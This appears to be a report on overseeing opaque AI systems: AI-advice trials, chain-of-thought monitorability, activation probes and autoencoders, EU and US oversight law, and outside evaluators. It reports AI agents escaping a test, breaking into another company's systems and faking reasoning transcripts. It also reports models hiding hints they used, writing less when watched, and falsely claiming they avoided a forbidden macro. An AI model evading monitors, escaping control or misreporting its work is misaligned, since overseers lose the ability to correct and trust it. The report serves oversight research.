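Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. This seemed to help people notice the strange apartment, but a trial with doctors found no clear advantage. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 physicians worked on difficult cases with a customised chatbot. Those who saw the chatbot's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own opinion first scored 75% before seeing the chatbot's and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, though physicians who saw the chatbot's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial didn't include planted errors, so it can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

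The physicians who decided before using the chatbot then pasted their answers into it along with the case. It had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it had not done so. When it agreed with a physician, it may therefore have been repeating that physician's own opinion.

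## Supervising AI agents through their reasoning and internal activity

The clerk who checks the loan network reviews one answer at a time, but an AI agent may take thousands of steps before it delivers a result. An agent is a model that pursues a goal by running programs, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Checking 5,000 steps at 30 seconds each would take a person more than 41 hours. The steps can also look harmless individually. Copying a customer file, connecting to another computer and deleting a log are all routine, but together they may be a theft.

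Supervisors therefore often have a second AI model, the monitor, read everything and pass suspicious cases to a person. The same action can have an innocent purpose or a bad one, so developers also look for the agent's purpose in its chain of thought, the step-by-step text a language model writes before it answers or acts, and in its activations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the plan out. OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools.

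### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

A chain of thought can be as unfaithful as a post-hoc explanation. Researchers can't judge this by reading alone, because they don't know the real reasons for the model's answer, so they test faithfulness by supplying a reason themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

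Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and 40 answers change to the hinted option when a hint is added. The hint appears in the reasoning for 10 of those 40, a score of 25%. But models sometimes change their answers by chance. If another six answers changed to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one, that is an average of three per option, so about three of the 40 changes were probably chance too. Excluding them raises the score to 10 of 37, or 27%.

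In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint and made a similar correction.

| How often the reasoning mentioned a hint the model had used | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all kinds of hint | 25% | 39% |
| Hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to a system | 41% | 19% |

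In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These results are a bigger problem for explaining a model's answers than for supervising agents. Using a hint takes no working out, so a model can do it without writing anything. An agent trying to break into a computer has to find a weakness, choose its tools and recover from mistakes, and it may not be able to do all that without writing notes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, relies heavily on this argument. A transformer can do only a limited number of calculations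 one after another before it produces its next word, so on a long enough problem it has to use its own text as working memory.

The signatories called this a fragile opportunity. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. Training that rewards or penalises a model for the content of its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of several Claude models to this kind of training.

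Safety research also depends on readable reasoning. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a new training method cut the rate at which the model o3 withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI said the results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. That was already becoming harder. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the same research found models overusing words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" in senses that were hard to interpret.

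### What the 2026 measurements found

Written reasoning proved useful in July 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, said it would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). But the transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators had about 1,300 of them, and that the agents had successfully faked parts of roughly 7% of those evaluated. OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but the monitor had not been running.

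Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a substantial fall in monitorability. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives figures from more than 13,000 tasks that tested whether the model could change its written reasoning when told to. On reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models managed it far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. A high score is bad for monitoring because a model that can alter its reasoning on request could also leave out what a monitor is looking for.

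The score measures what Astra can do on request, not how often it hides anything unprompted, which other tests came closer to measuring. When researchers merely told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less of it. At the highest reasoning settings, some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, so a monitor would have seen only the actions.

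OpenAI also reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better. But if the warnings depended partly on the model's reasoning, a model that is harder to monitor would set off fewer of them even if its behaviour had not improved.

The argument about working memory still holds to some extent. In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. But models keep getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Tasks that require written reasoning this year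 may therefore not require it next year.

OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi expects that such monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, but accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Nobody has measured how long these monitors will remain able to do so.

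### Linear probes

A model may have to represent a thought in its activations even if it doesn't write the thought down. The easiest way to look for it is the linear probe, introduced in the section on how networks store concepts. Suppose a researcher wants to detect an agent's dishonest reports, and one layer of the model has only three activations.

1. The researcher collects reports known to be honest or dishonest, and records the activations for each. The averages are (0.2, 0.3, 0.2) for the honest reports and (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) for the dishonest ones.
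2. Subtracting the first average from the second gives the probe's direction, (0.6, −0.2, 0.4).
3. To score a new report, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. The honest average scores 0.14 and the dishonest average scores 0.70, so a natural cut-off is halfway between them, at 0.42.
4. A new report with activations (0.7, 0.4, 0.3) scores 0.42 − 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.46, and the probe flags it.

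Researchers usually check a probe on labelled examples held out of its training. They can also add the probe's direction to the model's activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. If it doesn't, the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies dishonesty.

That happens easily. Suppose all the dishonest examples were about money, none of the honest ones were, and the third activation responds to money. An honest report about an invoice, with activations (0.3, 0.2, 0.9), scores 0.50 and sets off an alarm. A lie about something else, with activations (0.7, 0.1, 0), scores 0.40 and does not set one off. The probe has learned a shortcut, as the COVID-19 networks did, and test examples with the same bias would not reveal it. If the researcher collects honest and dishonest reports on the same subjects, the third number in the direction falls to zero and the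 cut-off drops to 0.26. The invoice report then scores 0.14 and the lie 0.40, so the probe classifies both correctly.

Even with better examples, a probe can miss a concept that depends on how activations interact, because it only adds them up. If a model were dishonest whenever exactly one of two activations was 1, the dishonest cases would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the honest ones (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so a probe built from the difference between the averages would find no direction.

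Long tasks also multiply false alarms. A probe that wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000 would raise about five false alarms over 5,000 harmless steps. If the errors were independent, more than 99% of harmless runs of that length would contain at least one. A supervisor would have to either raise the cut-off for flagging a step, and so miss more real cases, or send the flagged steps to a slower, more careful check.

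### Asking a second model what the activations mean

A probe tests for one thing, which someone has to think of and label in advance. A more flexible tool is the activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers plain-language questions about them, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?"

To train an oracle, researchers need questions about a model's activations that they can already answer. They might tell a model to steer a conversation towards quantum mechanics, record its activations, and train the oracle to answer questions about what the model is doing. They then test the oracle on new questions with known answers. An oracle that does well on these tests may still fail on the questions supervisors care about most, such as what a model secretly intends, because nobody can label a large set of activations with the correct answers.

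Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built oracles and found two faults in them. Simply rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by about 10%. The oracles also confidently made things up. In a case about a request to bypass electronic locks, one invented an unrelated story about users choosing a memorable brand name. The researchers had used a simple training recipe with one narrow dataset, which probably made both faults worse. The question can also suggest an answer, so an oracle asked whether a model believes its user is Russian can guess something plausible without reading much from the activations.

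### Translating activations without a question

A natural language autoencoder, the main subject of their paper, removes the question. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a short description of them. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. If h is the original list of activations and ĥ the rebuilt one, training reduces the average of:

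|h − ĥ|²

The idea resembles the sparse autoencoder, but it uses a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of features. Nobody needs to label the activations, because the reconstructions are checked against the originals.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and reconstructing from the descriptions gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. They first trained both parts on summaries of ordinary text, which brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

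A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. The two parts could develop a code in which the choice or order of words carries information no reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

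The researchers also checked whether the descriptions matched something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. When the addition was large enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and the edit might simply have made mouse-related words more likely.

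A second experiment avoids that objection. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but a user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adjusted the activations to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the publicly available version of the model.

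The descriptions are often wrong in their details. When the verbalizer described a text about Korean royal records, it named a particular set of records that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more reliable than those that appeared once. Readers can check claims about the text against the text, but they can't check claims about what the model intends in this way. The verbalizer is also a large opaque network, and might infer things that the activations don't contain.

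For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to suggest explanations, then test them in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user early on as a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for training examples with a translated question and an untranslated answer, and found them. The method solved a practical problem, and anyone at the company could check the evidence in the training data.

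The method can also reveal information missing from a model's written reasoning. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are small reusable pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention this, but the method's descriptions referred to misleading the grader.

A harder test used a version of Claude with a hidden objective, made in much the same way as the one in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. The teams that succeeded in that game had the training data. With the new tool, AI investigators could find the cause of the model's behaviour without that data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the results depended heavily on the choice of layer, and in a real investigation nobody would know beforehand which layer to read. The output of autoencoders trained on a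 later layer described some of the model's odd habits but didn't identify the objective behind them.

The main obstacle to using the method on agents is the amount of computation it requires. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so translating every point in a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of text. The researchers consider much longer transcripts impractical, and an agent that takes thousands of steps produces far longer ones. A probe needs only one multiplication per activation, so a supervisor could run probes on everything and translate only the passages they flag, though this would miss whatever the probes miss.

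### An internal workspace in Claude

In July 2026 Anthropic published a cheaper kind of translation, which turns activations into single words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, and this one records how a small change in each activation at a middle layer affects each activation at the last layer, at the same word or a later one. The researchers average the table over 1,000 prompts to get J. They then apply it to the activations they want to read, h, and use the model's own final step to turn the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

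scores = softmax(W norm(Jh))

Here W is the table of weights that the model normally uses to choose its next token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activations make the model most likely to produce, now or later.

Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from a side effect of one prompt. Suppose a small increase in an activation changes the score for "fake" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 in three prompts, and the score for "blue" by 2.0, −0.9 and −1.0. The average change is 0.4 for "fake" and about 0.03 for "blue". The lens therefore connects the activation with "fake", even though "blue" had the largest single change.

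When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The comparison with a workspace comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for reasoning and speech, while most of its processing remains unavailable to them. The researchers argue that these word-like activations play a similar role in Claude, and take no position on whether it has experiences.

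To check that the words mattered, the researchers interfered with the corresponding activations. When they suppressed the workspace, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the activations for those words could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues wrote commentaries on the work at Anthropic's invitation. One commentary, by Neel Nanda, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights.

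The lens has limits as a monitor. It was built for concepts that fit in one token, although extensions can handle some longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. It also approximates the effect of each activation as linear. The short list of words it produces can be ambiguous. For example, "trick" might mean that the model is planning a trick or that it has detected someone else's.

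If complex reasoning has to pass through the model's workspace, a complicated hidden plan probably does too, which is encouraging for supervisors. But most of what the model represents lies outside the workspace, and an automatic habit, such as a simple backdoor, might never appear there.

### Monitors in use, but not as the main defence

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, which had proved difficult. The team now focuses on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, partly because written reasoning may become less informative. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata, in an essay on clean neurons, is more hopeful about understanding a network's parts,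 but supervisors need warnings now, and a partial translation can provide some.

Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving feasible, and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic already runs on models in use. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Anthropic's incidents in 2026 show the need for better ones, since the company has acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

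An unreliable monitor can still be a useful second check if it catches violations that the first one misses. Suppose a reasoning monitor catches 80% of an agent's serious violations and an activation monitor catches 60%. If their failures are independent, together they miss 8% (0.2 × 0.4). If the activation monitor catches only violations that the reasoning monitor also catches, they still miss 20%, and the activation monitor's only effect is to add false alarms.

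The evidence so far suggests that a model's written reasoning and its internal activity overlap only partly in what they reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In seven of 16 evaluations, the autoencoder found such signs in the model's internal activity in more than 5% of transcripts, although the model never wrote any down. In another evaluation, which tested whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the autoencoder found fewer signs than appeared in the written reasoning, apparently because the researchers had translated the activity for only 50 of the thousands of tokens in each response.

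## Oversight rules in high-stakes uses

Few laws require anyone to explain fully how a model works. Most require things like test results, a reason for turning someone down, or a person with the power to overrule the model, all of which a bank, hospital or army can provide without such an explanation.

The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, which sets its heaviest duties for uses it classes as high-risk. These include scoring people's creditworthiness, so the Act would cover the bank's loan network. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that built its own network would be both provider and deployer.

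| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly | December 2, 2027 |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | December 2, 2027 |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | August 2, 2026, on paper |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain decisions to the people they affect | August 2, 2026, on paper |

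Articles 13 and 14 were also due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending regulation that, according to the law firm Cooley, took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* attributes the delay to a lack of the technical standards that companies need to comply. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new date for high-risk AI built into products as August 2, 2028.

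The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Articles 73 and 86 are in a later chapter, so the delay does not cover them, but they concern only high-risk systems, and the article that defines "high-risk" is postponed. If a bank refuses an applicant today, she could argue that Article 86 already protects her, and the bank could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

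### What the AI Act requires

Article 13 requires less than the word "transparent" suggests. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable conditions in which it may cause harm and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. A provider can write most of this for a network nobody understands. Instructions for Pomerleau's driving network could have listed the roads it was trained on, but they could not have warned about bridges, because nobody knew the network relied on roadside grass until the vehicle swerved.

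Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. Interpreting the output is harder than providing a stop button, and awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, since even doctors trained in AI followed a chatbot's wrong advice. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no standard for how well the person and the system must perform together, so a provider could meet every requirement in Article 14 without showing that human review corrects more mistakes than it adds.

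Under the more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check helps only if the same resemblance doesn't mislead both people.

Article 73 comes closest to allowing for the possibility that the cause of a failure may be unknown. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused the harm, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for critical infrastructure. Finding the cause inside an opaque model can take much longer,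 so it matters that a reasonable likelihood is enough and that the provider can send an incomplete report first. The provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could spoil a later investigation. If this rule had covered the online shop's assistant, the shop would have had to preserve version 4 before trying to repair it.

Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Suppose a bank writes to an applicant that its network scored her below the cut-off, that a clerk reviewed her case, and that her missed payment counted most against her. The bank can prove the first two statements from its records. The third is a claim about how the network works, and the bank's best evidence for it may be a post-hoc explanation, which can be wrong.

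### A phone contract for €10 a month

European courts have already considered what the GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, requires companies to disclose about automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so the refusal made little sense to her. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and she asked for it.

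The EU Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, on February 27, 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the explanation must let the person understand the decision and challenge it. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not follow either. So a bank could not comply by sending an applicant the loan network's 541 parameters.

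A company can't refuse to explain its algorithm simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, and that body then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* reports that the company may keep the algorithm to itself but must explain it.

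The Court also suggested a kind of explanation that doesn't require anyone to understand the model. A company could tell a customer how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. A bank, for example, can find this out by rerunning its network with altered data.

Changing one fact at a time can fail, though. If either of two problems is enough for a penalty, as in model B, then removing one problem from someone who has both leaves the penalty in place. A bank that tested each fact separately would find that neither mattered, so it would also have to test combinations. Ten facts make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which a computer can test in seconds, but the bank would then have to choose which of several changes that would remove the penalty it should mention.

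CK's case concerned a company that would not explain its method, and it did not settle what a company must do when nobody knows the "principles actually applied". The right also covers only automated decisions, so a bank might try to avoid it by having a clerk sign every refusal. The Court limited that tactic in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, where it held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The right would still not apply if a clerk really reconsidered each case.

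### Lenders, hospitals and armies

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary describes some acceptable ways to choose the reasons, such as comparing the applicant's points for each fact with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The averages below are invented, and the applicant is the one from the points system with a pass mark of 70.

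| Fact | Applicant's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | 25 | 22 | None |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| Years in current job | 20 | 12 | None |
| Missed payments | 5 | 19 | 14 |
| Total | 65 | 72 | |

The letter would list missed payments first and debt second. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why these facts counted against her. A neural network has no points to compare, so lenders that use one usually need a post-hoc method to choose the reasons, and different methods can choose different ones. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender must give reasons even if its model is too complex to understand. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance on other matters, but this duty comes from the statute and the rule, which make no exception for complex models. Lenders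 can therefore formally meet the requirement with an opaque model, but an applicant has little way to check whether the reasons are true.

Banking supervisors also used to expect banks to test and challenge their models. According to the newsletter *The Diligence Wall*, US regulators replaced their main guidance on this in April 2026 with a version that they will not enforce and that excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. The new guidance would still cover the loan network. It might not cover a chatbot that interviewed applicants and recommended refusals, although the lender would still have to give a reason to any applicants it refused.

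Regulators of medical devices accept evidence that a device works. Patients do not normally receive an explanation of how a neural network read their scan, and the MASAI breast-screening trial shows that the evidence can be strong without one. But makers often do not need to run a trial, because many AI devices reach the US market by being substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, examined 521 authorisations by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found no published clinical validation for 226.

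Good evidence also goes out of date when the maker changes the model, so the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, the results it must reach and the risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its network for a new scanner and promise to release the new version only if that version finds at least as many cancers on a fixed set of scans. If the new version passes, the company needs no new application. Such a plan is a sensible way to handle foreseen distribution shift, but it is weaker against unexpected side effects, because retraining can change a network's behaviour on unusual inputs without changing its score on the test scans.

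Military rules rely most on human judgement. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. The January 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. The US government has long held that a commander may exercise this judgement by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, without directly controlling each shot.

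Requiring a person to make the final decision leaves open how much that person can know. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The operators could have held their fire, but they had about a minute to decide and few ways to find out that the classification was wrong. A lender's mistake can be reversed on appeal, and a trial can reveal a bad medical device before it reaches most patients. A person with a minute to decide has neither protection, so testing the weapon beforehand and choosing where to use it probably matter more than the final human decision.

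### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Rules for a particular use don't suit general-purpose language models well, partly because developers use these models internally long before anyone else does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Such evaluators could watch models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

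The negotiations were difficult. As late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They worried about trade secrets, but evaluators often need the details a company most wants to protect in order to judge a risk. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions.

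Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator in September, according to The Indian Express, but the details were still being worked out. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit METR. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, and the terms differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
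|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, and pre-approves the staff they can speak to | OpenAI decides on any request for more access |
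| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | The same kind of redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR may publicly criticise a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

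OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like", though it includes models' raw reasoning. Transluce will publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. An evaluator quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

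Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme look better than it is, because a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and they work for an authority that can order the bank to change.

A METR report of November 5 shows how redaction can limit what readers can check, even under the more generous terms. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR also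 disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's reading of it.

### What access cannot supply

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Even if it closed that gap, evaluators would understand the systems no better than Anthropic does. They face the same two problems as the loan applicant at the start of this report, secrecy and a lack of understanding, and access solves only the problem of secrecy.

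The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). He also admitted that he lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing and aiming at when they work together. More time would have helped the researchers with the reading, but OpenAI had no better method for understanding the agents either.

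Evaluators need no such method to check whether a monitor was switched on, whether staff ignored its warnings or whether the company did the tests it promised. METR lists two exercises from 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring. Both found new vulnerabilities. Whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices would be one of the easier things for an outsider to establish, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the company's four new assessments covers it.

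### Kroll and Green on who should answer for a system

In *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that people make too much of opacity. Somebody always decides that a system is fit for a purpose, he says, and regulators can hold that person or organisation to account for that decision. They can ask what the system is for, what its makers assumed, how they tested it and what records they keep. The bank can say who set the cut-off at 0.5, which past borrowers the training data left out and how often the network is wrong, all without reading the network's weights. Kroll suspects that calling a system inscrutable often protects those who run it. COMPAS supports his view, since defendants could not examine it because its makers kept it secret, not because of its mathematics. So does the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI had a monitor that would have raised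 the alarm but was not running it.

He goes too far in claiming that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanism. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model. His approach also works best for a system with a definite purpose. A bank can test a loan network on loans, but no list of tests covers everything people ask of a chatbot, and tests may miss a backdoor or a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. In those cases, the system may be unsafe even if good records show that the company was careful.

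Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, worries about rules that only appear to provide accountability. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make it easier to adopt faulty systems. Officials can answer criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the system. When a decision goes wrong, that person gets the blame, even though the vendor built the system and the agency chose it.

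A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after seeing his COMPAS risk score. Loomis objected that he could not examine how the program produced the score. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores, with written warnings about their limits, partly because the judge makes the final decision and can disregard the score. The court did not require evidence that judges who read the warnings can tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one.

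Green's first conclusion is too strong as a general rule. The Siemens factory workers described earlier improved on their AI once they had a heatmap, so people can oversee an opaque system when they have something to check. Green's remedy allows for this. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence for public review before it adopts the algorithm.

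Kroll and Green disagree less than they seem to, because both would question the organisation before the person reviewing its decisions. The AI Act partly does this by placing duties on providers and deployers, but Article 14 doesn't require Green's experiment. A bank could run one cheaply by planting known errors among old applications, such as a missed payment that belongs to another customer, and measuring what share of the errors a clerk catches and what share of correct answers the clerk reverses. If the network is right 90% of the time and the first share is less than nine times the second, the clerk is making the decisions less accurate, and the bank could no longer offer the clerk's signature as a reason to trust them.
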